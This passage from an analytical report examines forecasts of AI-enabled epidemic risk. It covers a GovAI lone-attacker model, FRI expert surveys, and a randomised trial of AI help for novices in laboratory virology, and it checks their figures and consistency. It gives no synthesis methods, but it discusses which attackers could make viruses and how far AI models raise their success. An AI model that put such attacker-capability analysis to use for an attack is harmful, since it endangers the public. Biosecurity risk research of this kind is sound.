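The comment doesn't mention AI, but applying its reasoning to FRI's influenza scenario would probably mean adding the extra risk from AI to the historical rate. AI advice could give a lone attacker some of the missing knowledge but not the equipment or materials, and it would barely change the number of accidents in existing laboratories. A forecaster would then have to estimate how many lone attackers there are and how often a lack of knowledge is all that stops them. The commenter describes unpacking every route as "a monumental task" and assigns no probability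 to any of them.

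## Does a step-by-step model give a similar rise?

In a 2025 report for GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI policy, Righetti estimates the risk of an epidemic from a single route, "lone wolves". He defines these as one to five people who want to cause harm and don't take orders from a state or a terrorist organisation. He puts the chance that they cause an epidemic at 0.15% a year, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 1.4%. If AI gained two capabilities and nobody added safeguards, he estimates that the chance would rise to about 1.0%, with an interval from 0.15% to 13%.

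That is a sevenfold rise, compared with four- or fivefold in the survey. But the two exercises estimate different things, and some people worked on both.

### Six estimates for three groups

Righetti divides possible attackers into people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates"), and everyone else. For each group he estimates how many have enough money to try, what share could make a virus as complex as influenza in a working laboratory, and what share of those would also get past obstacles outside it, such as the police. He then estimates how many would try in a given year, how likely a released virus is to cause an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic would kill. He counts an outbreak as an epidemic if the disease spreads between people and causes more than 10,000 excess deaths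 within three years.

There is little historical evidence about technical ability, and Righetti knew of no published test of how well novices do laboratory work. He therefore relied on expert opinion, including answers from the 2025 survey, and on loose comparisons with error rates in surgery and gliding. He used past terrorist plots to help estimate how long people persist. He assumes that of those who put in a month of effort, about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. An AI that helped only the most patient novices would therefore have little effect on the overall success rate. To raise that rate much, an AI would have to make people competent within three to six months.

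He used other difficult crimes to assess the obstacles outside the laboratory. In a database of attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 10 of the 48 individuals who sought biological agents got them. Of 23 sophisticated heists, 18 succeeded.

Intent depends most on the historical record. The same database lists 13 cases between 1993 and 2024 of people pursuing biological agents other than toxins. Righetti assumes that about half of them had a degree, and that the world had 21 million science graduates with enough money throughout the period:

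6.5 cases / (21 million people × 30 years) ≈ 0.01 per million people a year

In his main text, he also compares such attempts with plots to assassinate US presidents, and gives a rate of about 0.1 per million, which seems to be a slip. He counts 32 plots since the Second World War in an adult population averaging about 175 million, which is one plot per 430 million person-years, or 0.002 per million. His appendix has roughly the right figure. His final estimate for science graduates, 0.03 per million, is above both historical rates once the slip is corrected.

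An estimate can reasonably exceed the public record, because police don't publicise every foiled plot. Righetti found about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intended to use it. He uses a rate of 0.3 per million for biologists with doctorates, because he thinks they are more aware of the option and more likely to succeed.

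The estimate that a released virus has about a 20% chance of causing an epidemic is based largely on private conversations with experts. The estimate of the average number of deaths, about 2.5 million, is based on the long record of natural epidemics.

### Does the arithmetic work?

Righetti's baseline can be checked by hand:

| | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
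| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make the virus | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of those who get past other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| People who could succeed | 20,100 | 52,000 | 52,000 |
| Attempts a year per million such people | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attacks a year | 0.0060 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |

The attacks add up to 0.0081 a year, or a chance of about 0.81%. A fifth of them cause an epidemic, which gives 0.16% a year, very close to the published 0.15%. (The published figure comes from simulations that draw each estimate from a range, so an exact match would be a coincidence.)

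Righetti's summary tables describe the third row as the share who would be "caught or stopped", but a more detailed table calls the same kind of figure a success rate. The detailed table must be right, because if 67% of the biologists and 26% of the others failed, about 306,000 people could succeed, far more than the 89,000 he reports. Reading the figures as success rates gives 124,000, and most of the remaining gap disappears if "everyone else" has a 0.05% chance of making the virus, as in another of his tables.

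The last step fits less well. An annual chance of 0.15% and an average toll of 2.5 million would mean 3,750 deaths a year, but Righetti reports 2,000. He calls this figure "expected deaths", which usually means an average, but it is the median of the simulations and well below their average.

### What does the assumed AI change?

In Righetti's main scenario, AI passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months from 1% to 11%. It also lets science graduates write an attack plan that judges chosen by the US national security community score 7 out of 9. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet averaged 3.5.

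Righetti leaves the row for outside obstacles unchanged, so the planning test has no visible effect on the result. Better plans would help attackers, but people who could make a virus only with AI would be less exceptional than those who could do it alone. He assumes these two effects cancel out.

He makes two further changes that the tests don't measure. If AI helps science graduates this much, he reasons, it would also help the other two groups, and more people would try if they thought they could succeed. Applying his changes one at a time shows how much each contributes:

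| Cumulative change | Chance of an epidemic per year | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.16% | 1 |
| Science graduates' ability rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% | 3 |
| Biologists' ability rises from 20% to 40%, everyone else's from 0.1% to 1% | 0.69% | 4 |
| Attempts double among science graduates and everyone else | 1.14% | 7 |

The laboratory trial's result alone triples the risk. The rest of the sevenfold rise depends on Righetti's judgement about who else would benefit and how many more people would try. In this table, doubling the number of attempts adds more than the help to the other groups, but it would add less if it were applied earlier.

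Righetti found the same interaction when he varied the estimates for science graduates. Raising their ability to 10% left the median below 10,000 deaths a year, and raising their rate of attempts to one per million left it below 33,000. Raising both took it above 100,000.

Biologists with doctorates account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk, despite being less than 0.1% of the people counted. In the AI scenario, their share falls to about a fifth, and science graduates account for 60%.

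Another scenario adds AI that helps identify a virus capable of causing an outbreak like COVID-19. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only to 1.3%, but the median number of deaths a year rises from 14,000 to 52,000 because the epidemics are larger.

### What did the reviewers change?

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti chose experts whose published work showed different views. They included Gary Ackerman, who studies unconventional weapons, and Kathleen Vogel, who has written a book on whether fears about bioweapons are exaggerated. Each expert received $1,000 and each superforecaster $400 for about five hours of work.

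Reviewers read a draft with Righetti's reasoning, then gave a low and a high estimate for each parameter. An online version of the model showed them what their estimates implied, but they could give a different final answer. Afterwards they saw a summary of everyone's responses and could revise their own.

| | Baseline | With both AI capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 13%) |
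| All 11 reviewers, median | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Six experts, median | 0.2% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.08% to 4.3%) |

The abstract on GovAI's website gives 0.1% and 0.6% as Righetti's own conclusion, but the full report attributes those figures to the reviewers. A newspaper could quote either pair as "the GovAI estimate".

The experts' forecast only tripled. They expected AI to increase the number of people who could make a virus and get past the other obstacles from 75,000 to 350,000, while Righetti expected an increase from 89,000 to 981,000. One reviewer doubted that AI could solve the technical problems for a lone attacker.

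On several parameters, individual reviewers gave ranges that did not overlap. The group medians were much closer to Righetti's figures. The clearest gap was in intent, where the superforecasters' range for science graduates was about three times higher than his. Four reviewers argued that people with technical degrees are less likely to turn to terrorism, while two argued that they are more likely to. Both groups thought that the chance of a release becoming an epidemic should depend on the attacker's training, while Righetti used 20% for everyone.

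One reviewer considered assuming that AI would lead more people to try but rejected this as too speculative, and two others raised the same concern. Without that assumption, Righetti's figures give 0.69%, close to the reviewers' 0.6%.

### How close is the match with the survey?

| | 2025 survey | Lone-attacker model |
|---|---|---|
| Who causes the epidemic | Anyone | One to five people acting alone |
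| Accidents | Probably included | Excluded |
| Deaths | More than 100,000 | More than 10,000 |
| Period | 2028 | Any one year |
| Assumed AI | One capability at a time | Laboratory help and attack planning together |
| Baseline | 0.3% | 0.15% |
| With the assumed AI | 1.5% (VCT), 1.25% (50% of non-experts make influenza virus) | 1.05% |

The model leaves out states, larger groups and accidents, which should make its figure lower than the survey's, and Righetti suggests that accidents explain part of the gap. But its lower death threshold should make the figure higher, by an amount that depends on how many epidemics kill between 10,000 and 100,000 people. Righetti's range for deaths starts at 100,000, which suggests that few do, but small epidemics are much more common than large ones in the historical data he cites.

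The survey scenario most like Righetti's is the one in which AI enables 10% of non-experts to make influenza virus, since 11% of science graduates can do so in his. FRI's summaries give no figure for that scenario, but in his appendix Righetti compares his result with what he considers the closest point in the survey, where the forecast rose from 0.3% to about 2%. That would be a strange median expert forecast for the 10% scenario, because the median for the 50% scenario was only 1.25%. The 2% may come from another question or group of respondents, so it is weak evidence that his result closely matches the survey's.

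The result also depends on who counts as a "non-expert". If the term includes people without a science degree, then 10% of "everyone else" could make the virus, instead of Righetti's 1%. Changing that one figure in his AI scenario would raise the risk from 1.1% to 3%.

At higher success rates, the model's estimate is well above the survey's. If AI enabled half of science graduates to make the virus, with everything else as in the AI scenario, the model would give a risk of about 3.6% a year, almost three times the survey's 1.25%. In the model, each additional capable person adds the same risk. The survey respondents seem either to have thought the extra people would add less risk or not to have worked out how many there would be.

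The apparent agreement between Righetti's 0.15% and the survey's 0.3% is partly a result of comparing different kinds of number. Righetti's figure is near the middle of a range whose top is about 70 times its bottom. Survey respondents had to give one number, and someone unsure about the true risk should give the average of the possibilities, though some may have given a middle estimate instead. If Righetti's results are roughly log-normal, the skewed shape he assumes for many of his inputs, their averages are about 0.35% for the baseline and 2.6% with AI. Both are above the survey's medians, even though the survey covers many more ways for an epidemic to start.

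### Is the agreement independent?

Righetti, an author of the model, is also listed second of thirteen authors on the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. The institute recommended the five superforecasters who reviewed the model, choosing people who had given high-quality answers in the survey. Righetti didn't know their views in advance, but they had already thought about the same questions for the survey.

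The reviewers' agreement with Righetti is weak confirmation of his estimates because they saw them before giving their own. He acknowledges that giving people more information also anchors them to it. A reviewer with five hours is also unlikely to redo a long analysis from scratch. The review is better evidence that specialists found none of his individual estimates absurd.

His agreement with the survey is somewhat stronger evidence, because he says he hadn't seen its 0.3% median when he made his baseline estimate. But he did use the survey respondents' answers on technical ability, and his 1% figure for science graduates matches theirs.

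Righetti used his own figure for intent instead of the survey's. The survey's central answer implies about 10 attempts a year per million biologists with doctorates, more than 30 times his figure. He thought that some of the answers were unreasonably high and that people might have misread the question. If he had used the survey's number, his baseline would have been about 4% a year, or just over 2% if he had also used the survey's lower estimate of biologists' ability. Both are many times the 0.3% that the median respondent gave for epidemics from all human causes.

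This counts against the suspicion that the model only reproduces the survey respondents' opinions. It also means the two baselines are close only because Righetti rejected one of the survey's answers. He had good reasons, since 10 per million would mean at least one serious attempt a year among biologists alone, and the historical record contains almost none. But the respondents' answers about parts of the problem still seem inconsistent with their answer about the whole.

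### Does the arithmetic hide the guesses?

A sceptic could say the model makes a personal judgement look like a measurement. Righetti's appendix describes the overall estimate for every parameter as a subjective judgement. Multiplying six of these estimates produces a figure such as 1.05%, which looks more exact than any of them. One reviewer complained that the process would compound errors and said, "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

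Long chains of estimates also tend to give answers that are too low. People who have made a virus despite great difficulty are probably unusually capable, so they should also be better than average at avoiding the police. A forecaster who forgets this will multiply by too low a probability of avoiding the police. Righetti warned reviewers about this problem, but one replied that the two kinds of success were too intertwined to separate.

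He writes that he raised the chance of getting past outside obstacles to 50% for the less-trained groups, to allow for their unusual ability, but the figure is 26% in the tables and 33% in the executive summary. With 50%, the baseline would be 0.20% and the AI scenario 2.0%, nearly twice the published result.

But readers can find this inconsistency and calculate its effect only because Righetti published the steps, which they don't have for a survey respondent who wrote 1.5%. The steps also let someone who thinks 1.0% is far too high say whether they doubt that AI would teach novices, that novices would want to attack, or that the virus would spread.

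Righetti's guesses about the intent of biologists with doctorates span a factor of 100, compared with 10 for their technical ability and 4 for the chance that a release becomes an epidemic. Better information about intent would therefore improve the baseline estimate the most. It matters much less for the size of the increase, because dividing every group's rate of attempts by ten would also divide both the baseline and the AI result by ten, leaving the rise at sevenfold.

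The increase depends mainly on how many more people AI would enable and how many more would then try. Researchers can measure the first in a laboratory trial with novices. The second would remain a guess even after a perfect trial, although Righetti notes that governments may hold private information about intent.

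## Did forecasts change when evidence arrived?

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, ran a trial of this kind. It gave 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. About half could use leading AI models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. Before the results were known, FRI asked 77 people to predict them and to forecast the risk of a large outbreak in 2028. Three months later, FRI told them the results and asked them to forecast the risk again.

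Righetti, who built the lone-attacker model and co-wrote the 2025 survey, is also one of the trial's two senior authors. This overlap matters less here than it would for a set of estimates, because Active Site registered its main measure in advance and the scientists who checked participants' samples didn't know which group had produced them. Two funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the advisory board, but no funder had authority over the design.

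### What did the novices manage to do?

Most participants were undergraduates and half came from biological sciences, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They had up to 156 hours in a fully equipped laboratory and had to work out how to do each task without a teacher. The AI group could use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3. These versions lacked the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the filters can't explain a poor result.

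The main measure in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

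The separate tasks look somewhat better for AI. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives these success rates:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out tiny volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

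None of the differences in the last four rows was statistically significant, although cell growth came close. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the advantage in cell growth was significant (80% versus 62.5%). But that comparison leaves out everyone who dropped out, which can unbalance randomly assigned groups.

After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect (1) and the possibility that AI made success less likely (below 1). They estimated an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. For the three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

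An analysis that researchers choose after seeing the results deserves less weight than one they registered beforehand. But other versions of the statistical model gave similar pooled estimates, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones. A modest benefit from AI still seems more likely than none.

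The trial was too small to settle whether mid-2025 models help novices. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Because so few participants did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

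A moderate effect would barely change Righetti's lone-attacker estimate. If AI made everyone except biologists with doctorates 1.32 times as likely to be able to make the virus, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.16% to about 0.18%, by this report's arithmetic. At 2.35 times, the top of the interval, it would be about 0.22%. Righetti's AI scenario assumed an elevenfold improvement for science graduates, and nothing in the trial suggests that mid-2025 models could provide one.

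A real attacker might do better or worse than the participants. Active Site made success easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, letting people do the tasks separately, and choosing a virus that is generally simpler to make than influenza. But a determined person could continue for longer than eight weeks and might learn to use AI better. Righetti, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate what AI would do outside them.

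### How well did forecasters predict the trial?

Parry and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. These were the median predictions for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks:

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

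The median biosecurity expert was between the superforecasters and the virologists.

Chance could explain why fewer people in the internet group succeeded than forecast. If the true success rate for novices were 12%, five or fewer of the 76 would succeed about one time in ten. Chance can't explain the shortfall in the AI group. If the true rate were 27%, four or fewer of the 77 would succeed about one time in a million. Even at the superforecasters' forecast of 16%, the probability would be only about 0.4%.

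The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate. Their main mistake was to overestimate novices, perhaps because people who do a procedure every week forget how hard it was to learn. They also expected AI to make the smallest proportional difference. Their two medians imply that AI makes a novice 1.33 times as likely to succeed, which is almost exactly what Hong and colleagues estimated for the core tasks, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The ratio of two medians need not match any one person's view.

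The ranking of the groups is uncertain because there were only 17 virologists. None of the differences Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant, although the three groups kept the same order in more than three-quarters of the simulated resamples. The evidence for a general overestimate is much stronger. Active Site's own planning figures were further off than the median forecast.

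For the 2025 survey, this casts more doubt on the 1.5% forecast for the VCT scenario than on the 1.25% forecast for the influenza scenario. FRI told respondents how many non-experts AI had enabled in the influenza scenario, but in the VCT scenario they had to judge for themselves what a high test score would mean in a laboratory. If they overestimated this as much as the later respondents did, their forecast was probably too high. The trial comes close to testing that judgment directly, because the models available to the novices included o3, which had matched the top virology team.

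The 15 respondents who predicted the trial most accurately gave a median outbreak forecast of 0.18% for 2028, compared with 0.3% for all respondents. Ten of the 15 were superforecasters and five were biosecurity experts. The gap between the two medians is much smaller than the differences within either group, so skill at predicting the trial is a poor guide to someone's view of the wider risk.

### From 0.3% to 0.2%

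Of the 77 respondents, 65 answered the second survey. After learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast among the 65 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 respondents who best predicted the trial's results, six lowered their forecast, eight left it unchanged and one raised it, and the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

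The evidence that forecasts tended to fall is fairly strong, but the size of the fall is less certain. If the 35 people who changed their forecast had been equally likely to raise or lower it, the chance of at least 26 lowering it would have been less than 1%. Most forecasters use round numbers, so a few people near the middle can move the median from 0.3% to 0.2%. A footnote by Parry and colleagues gives 0.2% as the starting median for all 77 respondents in one of their charts, while their text gives 0.3% for the same 77, a discrepancy as large as the reported fall.

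The trial may not have caused the whole change. Respondents also saw one another's forecasts before the second survey, and three months had passed. The range of the middle half of forecasts narrowed notably, as one would expect when people can see that their answers are far from everyone else's. Some respondents with high forecasts may have lowered them for that reason alone. The narrower range also isn't evidence of accuracy, because a group can converge on a wrong number.

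The median forecast fell less than respondents' other answers suggest it should have. For a 2026 repeat of the trial with newer models, their median outbreak forecast was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded and 0.7% if 25% did. Before the results, the median respondent expected 27% to succeed with 2025 models, and presumably at least as many with newer ones. Someone who held all these views should have started at about 0.7% or higher, then fallen to around 0.3% on learning the result. The median forecast instead started at 0.3% and fell to 0.2%.

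This comparison uses medians, so it doesn't prove that any individual was inconsistent. Parry and colleagues also don't specify which round the 0.3% and 0.7% come from, and people may have answered differently once they knew how badly novices had done. Still, respondents don't seem to have derived their overall forecast from what they expected AI to do for novices. They may have written down a small number for "a large outbreak next year or so" and connected it with the trial only when a question required it.

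### How much of the risk depends on novices?

The outbreak forecasts rose almost in a straight line with the assumed success rate, reaching 1.3% at 50%. If s is the percentage of novices who succeed with AI, a line through the forecasts for 5% and 50% is:

risk ≈ 0.19% + 0.022% × s

The three median forecasts imply a risk of about 0.2% if no novice could complete the tasks, nearly two-thirds of the 0.3% forecast at 5% success. That suggests that respondents saw much of the risk as coming from people who don't need this kind of help, such as trained scientists, state programmes and laboratory workers who have accidents. These are this report's own inferences, as Parry and colleagues did not ask about zero success or divide the risk by source.

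A reported 0.3% could be anything from 0.25% to 0.35%, and a reported 1.3% anything from 1.25% to 1.35%. Rounding alone therefore puts the estimated risk at zero success anywhere from about 0.13% to 0.25%. The relationship may also not be a straight line below 5% success, where there are no forecasts to check it against. Some respondents may have kept their forecast near 0.3% because they had already given a similar number, not because they had a view about who would cause the outbreak.

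Other evidence fits the inference, though. Respondents cut their forecasts of an outbreak by much less than their estimates of how many novices could make a virus, which makes sense if most of the risk comes from sources other than novices. In Righetti's model, people without a doctorate in biology account for only about a quarter of the baseline, even though the model leaves out states and accidents.

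The line implies that if half the novices succeeded, about 1.1 of the 1.3 percentage points would depend on them. Respondents could therefore think that novices pose little danger today but would be the main danger if AI became good enough at teaching them. Someone with that view should barely react to a trial in which 5% succeed but react strongly to one in which 25% do.

### Why wasn't the later forecast 1.5%?

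By April 2025, o3 had met the VCT condition for the 1.5% forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) first survey. Active Site first approached FRI about the new survey that August. An expert who had answered 1.5% in the first survey, and had learned nothing else that mattered, should have given 1.5% as their ordinary forecast in the new survey. Before anyone told respondents how the trial had gone, the median in the new survey was 0.3%, the same as the 2025 baseline.

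This is hard to attribute to chance. About three-quarters of the new respondents gave 1% or less, so 1.5% was well above their median.

The two surveys had different respondents, and FRI doesn't report how many people took both. The new group may have worried less to begin with, but then its forecast after the VCT result would match the earlier group's forecast without it only by coincidence. If the new respondents agreed that the result made an epidemic five times as likely, their forecast without it would have been about 0.06%. The share of superforecasters doesn't explain the lower forecast well either. They made up 39% of the new sample, whereas the 1.5% came only from experts, but superforecasters in 2025 had given similar answers to the experts.

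The new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. That should have raised the forecast, so it makes the result slightly harder to explain.

Some respondents may not have known about o3's result. Parry and colleagues don't mention telling them, and a virologist who doesn't follow AI could easily have missed it. The biosecurity experts are more likely to have known, since both FRI and the press had covered the result. FRI could easily check this by giving half the respondents the VCT result before asking for a forecast, then comparing the two halves' forecasts.

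Safeguards could explain part of the gap, because the median expert in 2025 expected them to bring the risk back to 0.4%. But neither the screening laws nor the ban on open release was in force in late 2025. Developers had strengthened their own protections, and some respondents may have trusted these or expected governments to act before 2028. Still, respondents would have had to be very optimistic to expect nearly the full benefit of a package that nobody had adopted.

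A better explanation is that the condition came true in a milder way than respondents had pictured. The 1.5% forecast averaged over all the ways the VCT result could come about so early, including some in which AI had advanced sharply in general. By August 2025, people could see that a chatbot had matched the virologists while getting more than half the questions wrong, and that there was no sign of a wave of amateur virus-making. Because experts had learned much more than the score, they could consistently forecast 1.5% before the result and 0.3% after it.

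It's also possible that people don't follow their conditional forecasts. Someone may sincerely predict that they would be five times as worried if AI passed a certain test, then hardly notice when it does. The answers about the trial also suggest this, since respondents' overall forecasts didn't match what they expected of novices and what they said about the risk. Two surveys with different people and different definitions both had a median of 0.3%, which may partly be a default that feels right for something very unlikely but not absurd.

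The last two explanations are probably the most important, but they can't be told apart from the published results. The best way to do so would be to ask the original 46 experts again. If they now gave 1.5%, the two surveys had reached people with different views. If they gave 0.3%, they could explain whether o3 was less dangerous than they had expected or whether they had never connected the two answers. Until someone asks them, 1.5% is better described as what experts said they would think if the condition came true than as what they think now that it has.

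### Do newer studies point to more help from AI?

The trial's result looks surprising next to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the computer-based study that raised doubts about refusals. That study tested the same generation of models. It gave novices eight sets of biology problems, including the VCT, and let some of them use AI. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may overstate the novices' advantage.

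This study was small. Ten people without a science background did most of the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without AI, and 47 people who could program typically did one longer task each. But the effect is probably too large to be chance. The models were much the same as in Active Site's trial, so better AI can't explain why the benefit was so much larger. It was probably larger because the work was done on a computer, where a correct answer from the model is the finished product. In a laboratory, the novice still has to carry it out.

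Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices must sometimes have ignored good answers or asked poor questions. Hong and colleagues saw signs of the same problem. In their trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over time, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. But participants who used AI more were not more likely to succeed at growing cells, so encouraging people to use it may not be enough.

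Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues examine the trial's chat records in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, which SecureBio and RAND published on 6 November 2026. They conclude that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, which suggests that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. They also show that 2026 models give more accurate advice on the same kind of problem. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often got the DNA assembly task wrong, the only task on which the AI group did worse.

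The reason novices failed matters a great deal for 2028. A more accurate chatbot would change little if they failed because they were clumsy, but if the chatbot misled them, the obstacle may already be shrinking. The analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues makes the second explanation more plausible. However, novices need more than correct advice to succeed, and nobody can tell from old chat records whether they would have followed a better answer properly. SecureBio also developed the VCT, so it has some interest in showing that models' knowledge matters in practice.

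Developers have been measuring some of the same things. Zhang and colleagues report that in Anthropic's own trials, Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 notably helped novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also from 6 November 2026, introduces a test of 100 routine tasks in which a model interprets raw laboratory data, such as ambiguous images and failed experiments. It compares GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and reports improvements as well as continuing weaknesses. Interpreting messy results is closer to what the novices needed than answering a well-written question. But the test measures a model working without a novice, a setting in which models have usually done well.

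There is also very little evidence about people with training. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may benefit more from AI than novices, since they can recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next. If much of the baseline risk comes from trained people, forecasters could learn more from a trial with them than from another trial with beginners. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting such studies, although he expects them to be much harder. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

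A more recent forecast suggests that people still give much higher probabilities when told to assume faster progress. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, FRI asked its panel of AI experts between May and June 2026 how likely it was that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2050. The median expert gave a 1% chance if AI progress was slow and 5% if it was rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

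The panel wasn't asked specifically about epidemics, so its figures don't update the 0.3%. In 2025, a single virology test score raised a forecast fivefold. In 2026, the difference between a capable assistant and a machine better than any human also raised one fivefold. The events, periods and respondents were different, and the multiple for a catastrophe by 2030 was larger, at about 12. But if forecasters were sensitive to how much AI had advanced, one would expect the second change to matter far more than the first. Perhaps people raise their forecasts about fivefold when a question describes AI as much better than they had assumed.

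After seeing the trial's results, Parry and colleagues' respondents expected slow improvement in the laboratory. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. On the straight line above, that increase would raise the risk of an outbreak by about 0.1 percentage points. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the trial, which would make it possible to score these forecasts. Righetti has proposed running such trials every six months, but the first cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. A repeat would also need more participants to tell the two rates apart. With 77 people in the AI group, 7% and 11% would mean about five and eight successes, a difference that chance could easily produce.
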